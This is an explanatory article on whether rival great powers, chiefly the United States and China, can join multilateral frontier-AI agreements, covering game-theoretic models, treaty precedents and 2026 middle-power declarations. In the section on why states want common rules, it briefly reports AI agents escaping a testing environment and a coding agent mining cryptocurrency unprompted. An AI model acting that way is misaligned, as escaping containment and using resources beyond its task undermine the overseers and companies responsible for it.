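# Multilateral AI governance agreements and cooperation among rival great powers

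## The states that build advanced AI and the agreements under discussion

Multilateral AI governance agreements are commitments among three or more states about how governments and companies may build, test and use artificial intelligence. Some are legally binding, while others only state intentions. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China build nearly all of these models, and they are rivals in trade, technology and arms.

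The United States and China are great powers, states strong enough that others cannot force them to accept an agreement. Russia also counts as one on military questions. Middle powers, such as Norway, Canada or Singapore, have diplomatic influence or industrial strength but do not lead in frontier AI.

### Who builds frontier AI

The best public models come from a handful of American companies. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are among the best-known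 Chinese companies. A government that signs an agreement has to make its own companies comply, so China's government would have many companies to monitor.

Other countries are far behind. Mistral, the leading French developer, released a model in May 2025 that scored about 135 on the Epoch index. OpenAI had released one that scored about 147 the month before.

Much of the American lead comes from chips, because training and running a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised processors. Bogaart and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (September 2026) similarly put China's computing power at one-seventh of America's. The gap in ownership is even wider. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies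 owned just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

These counts are rough, partly because of smuggling. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Even if the count by country missed all of these chips, adding them would raise China to only about a fifth of the American total. Chinese factories will not close the gap soon either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the American lead is vulnerable because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

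How far Chinese models trail depends on the test and the date. Epoch AI found that they were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never less than four. The latest figure, which Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Raschka took its score on a combined index and counted the days since a closed model first reached that score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The method excludes models that companies have built but not released.

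Other measures give longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October, when the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, based on a benchmark where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

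A gap in test scores does not measure a gap in time, and a model can do well on general tests but badly on hard, specific work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That month, British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

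Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that the lag could grow to nine months, because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies had become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also identifies advanced chips and memory as China's binding constraint.

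A reasonable estimate is that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to eight months in 2026. An agreement without China would therefore exclude models about as good as the best American ones from earlier the same year.

### Why states want common rules

The harms of advanced AI cross borders, and a state that restrains only its own companies may fear losing ground to one that does not. Accidents and loss of control have already happened. The Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its AI agents had escaped their testing environment, and that Alibaba had earlier revealed that one of its coding agents mined cryptocurrency without being told to. Cyberattacks are another worry. In an Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working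 attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, and anyone in any country can download that model. Governments also fear that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, and that armies will hand decisions about killing or nuclear weapons to machines.

Governments do not agree on which AI issues matter most. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on a UN agreement on digital cooperation, said on the podcast Global Dispatches that many developing countries wanted to talk about access to AI and its use for development. Some suspected that "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now, but calls it very new. Governments also regulate AI differently at home. The European Union has binding law, the United States relies on voluntary pledges by companies, and China has tight state control, sector by sector.

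### Kinds of agreement, from weakest to strongest

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that a deal between the United States and China would be "like a one-page document". Whether one page is enough depends on the kind of deal.

- A political statement records a shared view and obliges nobody to act. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged the risks of frontier AI.
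- A confidence-building measure lowers the chance of a misunderstanding without limiting what anyone may build. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is the classic case, and the US-China channel for reporting AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, belongs here too.
- A common standard gives everyone the same technical rule or method. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and adopting it is voluntary.
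- A treaty with inspections binds its members in law and lets outsiders check them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit chemical plants.
- A treaty with sanctions adds penalties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bars its members from trading those chemicals with states outside it.

Most of the agreements that American and Chinese experts think are feasible soon are among the weaker kinds, near the top of this list. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in the Hindustan Times article that a narrow agenda had a better chance than a comprehensive agreement, and that shared concern about rogue models could be a start. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think-tank in Washington, suggested that both sides publish their evaluations of new models after release.

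*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, proposes a more ambitious design with several layers. National law would bind AI companies where they operate. States would agree on capability levels that trigger testing before release, report incidents across borders, and set up a scientific body to establish shared facts. Only the most capable systems would face inspections, which would rely on monitoring computing power.

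### Four ways to depend on rivals

People who say that AI governance "needs" China or the United States can mean different things, because an agreement can depend on rival great powers in four ways. It may depend on them in one way but hardly at all in another.

The states that build advanced AI may have to join agreements on it. An agreement signed only by states without frontier AI would cover almost none of it. Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, as a column in The Indian Express points out, so rules that apply only to Western developers would miss them.

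States that build advanced AI may have to let others verify that they are doing what they promised. This would probably require some access to data centres, chips or the models themselves. The United States would have more to open to inspectors than China would, because most of the world's AI computing power is on American soil.

The states that build advanced AI may have to bear penalties or impose them. A penalty is effective against a great power only if that power accepts it or others are strong enough and willing to enforce it. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which shows that the means exist, but it does so for its own purposes rather than to uphold a rule both countries have accepted.

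States that build advanced AI may also have to stay in an agreement when relations between them worsen. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, with inspections, but the United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Worsening relations can also disrupt talks on AI. The Hindustan Times article reports that hopes for the September 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping began to fade on 8 September, when American security agencies accused Chinese companies of systematically extracting data from American models.

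Agreements differ in how much they depend on the rival powers. A political statement requires little more than that the rivals join. A hotline also requires them to stay in, because it is only useful during a crisis. Companies may adopt a common standard before their government has signed anything, if they want to sell where it applies. A treaty with inspections and sanctions depends on the rivals in all four ways.

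### The veto and the consensus rule

International institutions might seem to offer a way round this dependence. For the most part their own rules build it in.

The United Nations Security Council can order all UN members to apply sanctions against a state, and can authorise the use of force. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs votes in favour from nine of its fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it by voting against. An abstention is not a veto. The Council therefore cannot punish the United States, China or Russia for breaking an AI agreement unless the offender allows it, and each of them can also protect a friendly state from punishment.

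Many other negotiations follow a consensus rule, under which any state, large or small, can block a decision. The rule slows agreements and often leaves them limited in substance, but no participant openly opposes those that emerge. The UN's talks on cyberspace followed this pattern. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and by 2015 had produced eleven voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The next round deadlocked in 2017, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival tracks, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. In 2021 both reaffirmed the eleven norms, which remain non-binding. The Indian Express column that recounts this history concludes that such a slow process cannot keep up with AI.

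Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have followed a similar course. States began the talks in Geneva in 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons that also works by consensus, and in 2026 they still had no binding treaty.

States can avoid both obstacles. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolutions do not oblige states to change their conduct. Willing states can also write their own treaty, but it binds only those that join.

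### Mediators and what they can offer

Where nobody can compel the rivals to agree, a third party may still be able to mediate, which means helping them reach an agreement they remain free to refuse. The lightest form of mediation, known as good offices, is offering a channel, a venue or a messenger without proposing terms. Switzerland did this for decades by carrying messages between the United States and Iran, which broke off relations in 1980. A more active mediator drafts texts and suggests compromises. States and organisations also appoint special envoys to conduct talks on their behalf. Some envoys mediate, while others negotiate for their own side.

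Leverage is different from enforcement power. Leverage consists of rewards or penalties that a mediator can use to change what the parties prefer, such as aid, investment or access to a market. Enforcement power is the ability to make a state comply, or to punish it if it does not. A rich middle power might have some leverage over Washington or Beijing, but neither it nor the UN Secretary-General has enforcement power over them.

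### Four views

There are four competing views on whether and how states can reach an agreement on advanced AI. One is that the United States and China must agree first, because they build the systems and a wider agreement without them would govern very little. Another is that other states can start without them by setting up rules and institutions that the two may join later. A third is that neutral states, envoys or the UN can bring the rivals together through mediation, even with no means of enforcement. The fourth is that the rivalry rules out any reliable agreement, since each side would expect the other to cheat, or to leave once the stakes were high enough.

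## The view that the United States and China must agree first

The view that Washington and Beijing must agree before any wider agreement on frontier AI can work rests mainly on an argument about participation. If either country stays out, the agreement does not cover a large part of the danger. Its members also restrain themselves while a rival gains ground, so they will be reluctant to promise much.

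### Who holds this view

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most powerful models. According to The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, the same essay argued for keeping American limits on selling China the best chips, so a person can hold this view without being sympathetic to Beijing. In China, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference that month that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

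Think-tanks made similar arguments before the Trump-Xi summit that September. The Lowy Institute's *Trump's Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net* argues that neither side will slow down alone, because the other would push ahead, so an effective global regime will require a deal between them. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges officials to discuss pacing directly. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* names the journalists Thomas Friedman and Sebastian Mallaby among those calling for cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that unless the superpowers work together, AI itself may win the race.

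In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a strategic case for this view. They argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of such an advantage gives the losing state reason to attack before the winner finishes. A system able to defeat whole armies would also be very hard to control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint out of self-interest alone.

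Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace holds a more modest version of this view. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) accepts that the two countries cannot make AI safe on their own, since some measures, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to happen everywhere. But Singer thinks the two countries have to build the foundation for everyone else, starting with how to test models for extreme risks.

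These writers worry about agreements that the two countries do not join. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported. The declaration covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. Other states could still endorse it, but it included no commitment from the two countries with the most advanced AI.

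### What kind of shared good AI safety is

Economists call something a public good, such as clean air, if nobody can be shut out of its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. Because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, each is tempted to free ride, or let others contribute instead. How much damage free riding does depends on how the contributions combine.

Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguished three ways in which individual contributions determine the supply of a public good. The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The examples below come from Anomaly's 2009 review of Barrett's book.

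- With total effort, the contributions add up. Slowing climate change works like this, and it can succeed without Monaco.
- With a weakest link, the smallest contribution sets the result. The world is free of polio only when the last country is.
- With a single best effort, the largest contribution sets the result. One country that can deflect an asteroid protects everybody.

Hirshleifer showed that free riding should do the least damage to weakest-link goods and the most to best-effort goods. A state that contributes too little to a weakest-link good lowers the result to its own level, so it cannot rely on the efforts of others. A best-effort good needs only one contributor, and each state hopes it will be another. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found this pattern when people played such games.

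Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether the idea of a public good fits AI safety at all. The idea seems to fit different parts of AI safety in different ways. A method for keeping a powerful model under control is a best-effort good, because one laboratory can find it and publish it for everyone. Restraint at the frontier is close to a weakest-link good, because if one developer releases a model that nobody can control, the caution of all the others does not contain it.

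But few countries can be the weak link in frontier AI. Norway cannot, for example, because it has no frontier developer. Ending polio takes every country on earth, while restraint at the frontier currently takes about two. This seems to be the best argument for the view, because the problem is as dangerous as a global one but involves very few parties. The argument does not extend to every AI risk, since Singer's laboratories are also weak links and are spread across the world.

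### Agreements that enforce themselves

No authority can enforce a treaty between states the way courts and police enforce a contract within a country, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each member must prefer staying in and complying to leaving or cheating, given how the others would respond. The others' threats must also be credible, meaning that they would want to carry them out if a member did leave or cheat.

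Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, separates two problems that negotiators often treat as one: getting states to take part in a treaty and getting them to comply with it. A state can usually leave a treaty by giving notice, so punishing cheats achieves little if leaving carries no penalty. Barrett argues that if members can deter states from staying out altogether, which is the largest breach a state can commit, they can deter smaller breaches without further measures.

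The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer managed this through its ban on trade with outsiders. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing access to most of the market, so each country wanted to join if the others did. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Russia backed down. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change set limits only for the 38 richest countries. The rest could free ride, and the rich had no assurance that their own cuts would solve the problem. Anomaly cautions that ozone-destroying chemicals were cheap to replace, unlike fossil fuels. Giving up a lead in AI looks more like the fossil fuel case.

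Punishing another state usually hurts the punisher too, and harsher punishments hurt it more. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because only stiff penalties would deter free riding there, and stiff penalties are rarely credible. A middle power would do itself great harm by cutting off trade with the United States or China, so only those two could plausibly punish each other on the scale required.

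Starting with two states is also easier in theory than starting with 190. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to show that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. Two states can hold each other to a bargain because each can respond to a breach by breaking it too. Barrett found that with three or more states, this threat may fail to sustain full cooperation, because the parties can always renegotiate and let the offender go unpunished.

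Treaties often address the fear of going first with a minimum-participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could set its threshold as a share of the world's computing power. The American share is large enough that a threshold of one-half could not be met without the United States. A threshold above 90% would also require China, which has about a tenth.

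### Pause or race

A small example shows when two rivals can be expected to hold back. Two states each choose whether to pause or race. Leaving the danger aside, each gets 3 points if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets −1. Each state that races also adds an expected loss of L to both states, where L is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Each state's expected loss is therefore L if one state races and 2L if both do.

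| What happens | Points for one state | If L = 1 | If L = 2.5 | If L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the other pauses | 5 − L | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| It pauses and the other races | −1 − L | −2 | −3.5 | −5 |
| Both race | 2 − 2L | 0 | −3 | −6 |

If the other state pauses, pausing gives 3 and racing gives 5 − L, so racing is better only if L is below 2. If the other state races, pausing gives −1 − L and racing gives 2 − 2L, so racing is better only if L is below 3.

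When L is below 2, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if both paused. When L is between 2 and 3, they face an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, in which each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. When L is above 3, each does better by pausing whatever the other does.

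A promise alone does not change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. With L at 1, a state that promised to pause still gains a point by breaking its word. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make a state pause as long as the other did, and a penalty of more than 2 would make it pause even if the other raced. No higher authority can impose such a penalty on the two states, but each can threaten to return to racing if the other cheats. If the game is repeated with L at 1, a state that cheats gains 1 point once and then loses 3 in every later round. The threat fails if the first state to cheat wins so completely that there are no later rounds, as people who believe in a decisive lead expect.

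Talk and inspections are much more useful in the assurance game, because each state wants to pause if the other does but is afraid of pausing alone. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. With the numbers above, a state should pause if it puts the chance of the other pausing above 3 − L. That threshold is 10% when L is 2.9 and 90% when L is 2.1. Katzke and Futerman argue that because an AI race is so dangerous, inspections could make a deal possible even if they were far from perfect. In this example, their argument holds when L is near the top of its range but not when it is near the bottom.

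When L is above 3, an agreement only records what both states would do anyway. Barrett notes that this may be one reason states keep most of the treaties they sign.

A state that cannot build frontier AI would not have raced anyway, so its promise to pause changes neither the number of racers nor L, the loss that one more racer adds. Such states could still affect the other numbers, for instance by closing their markets to a state that races alone, so that it gets less than 5. They could also produce evidence that changes what the United States and China believe about L.

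The example favors unilateral restraint by assuming that two racers are twice as dangerous as one. Suppose instead that restraint is a strict weakest-link good, so that a single racer brings the whole loss and a second adds nothing. A state facing a racer then gets −1 − L by pausing and 2 − L by racing, so racing is better by 3 points however large L is. For any L above 2, the game is an assurance game, in which a state does better by pausing only if the other also pauses.

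### Where the example is too simple

Researchers disagree about which of these games the real race resembles. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against the prisoner's dilemma, while *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, argues for it. The RAND paper's model is less one-sided than its title, because it includes states' beliefs about the costs and about how soon the technology will arrive. Root (2026), also at RAND, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is largely about the size of L, which nobody can measure.

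The two states are also not equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model with a leader and a laggard. In it, a safe win is worth 1, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and C is the harm from that catastrophe on the same scale. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the results are much like those above. Both race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. In between, they need trust to pause.

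If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it does best to pause once C passes about 1, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the laggard can take advantage of the leader's pause. Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause is easier when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

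Inequality might make China's signature less important. American security agencies say that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. If so, according to the Lowy Institute article, slowing frontier development in the United States would in practice slow it everywhere. China would then gain much less than 5 points by racing alone, and the United States could achieve a good deal by itself. Relying on this is risky, because Chinese companies might learn to do without American models during a long pause.

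The two governments may also estimate L differently. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* presents the argument of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat to humanity. American companies already use AI to build better AI and worry about losing control of the process. Chinese companies have less computing power and think that point is a long way off, while Beijing worries more about AI helping a mass movement to topple the Communist Party. Suppose Washington puts L at 2.5 and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing will race whatever happens, and Washington, knowing this, does best to race too. Talking about intentions would not help them, but talking about evidence might, if it raised Beijing's estimate above 2. This is a good reason to begin with shared testing, as Singer proposes.

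The example also treats each country as a single player. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that American technology leaders face the strongest pressure to race from one another, although they often say that China leaves them no choice. In China, only five of the ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to the research group Concordia AI. Even if the two governments made a sincere deal, each would still have to stop a race at home. Roussel and colleagues add that a president who has to win an election within four years may not choose what is best for the country over twenty.

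### The precedent of the UN cyber talks

The Indian Express column arguing that AI governance needs China cites the UN's cyber talks as evidence. In those talks, experts from rival governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms in 2015. Under the norms, states should not attack critical infrastructure or the teams that respond to computer emergencies, and should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for cyberattacks. They should also help other states that ask for assistance and report software flaws responsibly. The General Assembly endorsed the norms.

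The 2017 deadlock was over how the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyberspace. Two tracks followed, a Russian-sponsored one open to all UN members and an American-backed one limited to a small group of experts. A permanent UN forum has since replaced the Russian-sponsored track. The Indian Express column concludes from this history that consensus norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part in the talks.

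The history supports that lesson, but it does not show that the adversaries must agree first. The United States and China had already accepted the wider norms multilaterally when the experts finished their report in the summer of 2015. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made their own deal, against hacking to steal trade secrets, that September.

The rivals' participation was not enough either. In 2015 Russia helped write the norm against attacking critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In Barrett's terms, the talks had solved the problem of participation by requiring very little of the participants, but left the problem of compliance unsolved.

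### Does waiting give each rival a veto?

If multilateral AI governance can't begin until Washington and Beijing agree, either can block it by refusing and then blame the other. Something like this happened in September 2026, when David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Around the same time, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies.

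A minimum-participation clause can build this kind of standoff into a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among them and have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it, and it is still not in force three decades later.

Defenders of the view can reply that the United States and China have a veto because they can build frontier AI, and that they would keep it whatever the order of negotiations. Even if other states signed an agreement, either power could still race. Defenders can add that the first step need not be large. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said before the September summit that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement, only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. According to the Lowy Institute article, Australia and other governments should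 meanwhile flatter Trump with the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize for a deal with China.

The reply is convincing about restraint at the frontier, where no coalition of other states can replace the United States and China. It is a much weaker reason for other states to postpone everything else. States without a frontier developer can still agree on how to test a model or what counts as a serious incident, and that work would be useful to Washington and Beijing if they ever reached an agreement. The Indian Express column insists on China's involvement but still recommends that the middle powers act without waiting. It calls the new US-China incident channel the minimum foundation and recommends building something that both countries can join later.

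## The view that other states can start without them

States that build no frontier AI still buy it, make parts for it, test it and pass laws about it. People who want these states to start without the United States and China mostly accept that both will have to join eventually, but they think an early start can give the two powers reasons to do so.

Two groups of governments tried this in the autumn of 2026. Neither produced anything binding.

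### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, while leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three demands, each with a different addressee.

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
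- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The third demand is cautiously worded, since "explore creating" commits nobody to create anything. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the signatories did not specify the thresholds or set up a testing regime. They also did not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

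Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, including the president of the European Commission and both the president and prime minister of Finland. The published list therefore covers 20 countries, although press reports gave 21 or 22. The 20 are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

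The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. Italy did not sign either, so Canada and Germany were the only G7 signatories. The appeal remains open to others. On 28 October leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Romania's foreign minister took part, although Romania was not an original signatory. Attending showed interest but did not make a country a signatory. Experts from the interested states will study possible international mechanisms.

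Stubb and Støre have left the form of the institution open. Stubb told Politico that their "personal preference" was a body inside the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but that nobody should have to reject the idea just because of the UN label. DCNews, which relayed the interview, took this remark as a reference to Donald Trump, whose administration has rejected international control of AI. Støre also compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But he told Politico that the G7 and the G20 were more focused than the UN and could take up the subject.

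The IAEA is an awkward model for starting without the great powers, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members in 1957. Its compulsory inspections also fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect nearly everyone except the two countries that build frontier models. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the developing countries that distrusted talk of AI safety had this precedent in mind and feared another non-proliferation treaty.

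Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, raises a different objection, that governments have lost control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Spielkamp says that the EU and the United States could act today by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison terms or fines in the billions. This is an argument for starting with an even smaller group, since the EU could do its part alone.

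### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

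The companies promised more than the states did. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promised to publish what they know about their systems' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the systems, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Everyone agreed to work on a common evaluation method and to put non-sensitive results in a public repository.

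US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Britain and Japan also attended without signing. Google and Meta stayed out, and no Chinese company signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). There are no shared limits on risk, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

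Still, the Paris Call shows that a group of middle powers can get promises from two of the three leading American developers without the American government. The promises depend on the companies' willingness to keep them, and Washington can overrule the companies at any time, as it showed in June.

### How a coalition could affect states outside it

The most direct tool is a condition on market access. A group of states could ban the sale of any frontier model on its territory until independent experts have tested it. Developers would then weigh the cost of the test against the revenue from those markets. Because companies usually train one model and sell it everywhere, a model that passes the coalition's test has in effect been tested for the whole world. The EU already has a law of this kind. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company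 is based, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

Such a rule has gaps. It regulates sales, so a company can still build a dangerous model and use it internally, for instance to develop the next one. The rule also cannot keep open-weight models out of a country, because people can download them. And a company can decide that the market is not worth the trouble, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU.

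In the pause-or-race example, with an expected loss of 1, a penalty of just over 2 points was enough to make a state pause whatever its rival did. Losing export markets could plausibly be a penalty that large if the prize is ordinary commercial profit, but not if the government believes that the winner will dominate the world.

Control of supplies looks more powerful. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. The Dutch and German governments both signed the September appeal. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht mentions export controls on ASML's machines as one way for determined middle powers to slow AI down, though this might not serve Dutch or European economic interests.

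The Dutch can put little more pressure on China by withholding chipmaking machines. They have never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines there, largely because the United States pressed them not to. A ban would affect the United States slowly and indirectly, through TSMC, which makes most of the chips for American companies and already has the machines. Blocking new ones would limit growth over several years but leave existing factories running. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would do harm sooner, but ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop the company's production in return.

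The governments that could restrict the supply of chips also want larger AI industries at home, so they will hesitate to restrict it. On 3 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a European industrial initiative in which ASML and Mistral will build computing capacity for cutting-edge models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Jetten had signed both of the autumn's declarations.

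Common testing standards are a gentler tool and probably an easier one. If governments all test models the same way, their results are comparable, and a developer will find it harder to dismiss a bad one. If third countries develop the method, the United States and China also won't have to adopt each other's. Some of this work has begun. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November 2026 to explore sharing their practices for testing advanced systems. The weak point is access, because testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer or the developer's government lets them.

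A coalition can also make refusing to join embarrassing or inconvenient. Once many states treat a practice as unacceptable, investors, voters and military allies may start to object to it even in countries that never signed. The treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons have no trade penalties, so this is the main way they could affect outsiders.

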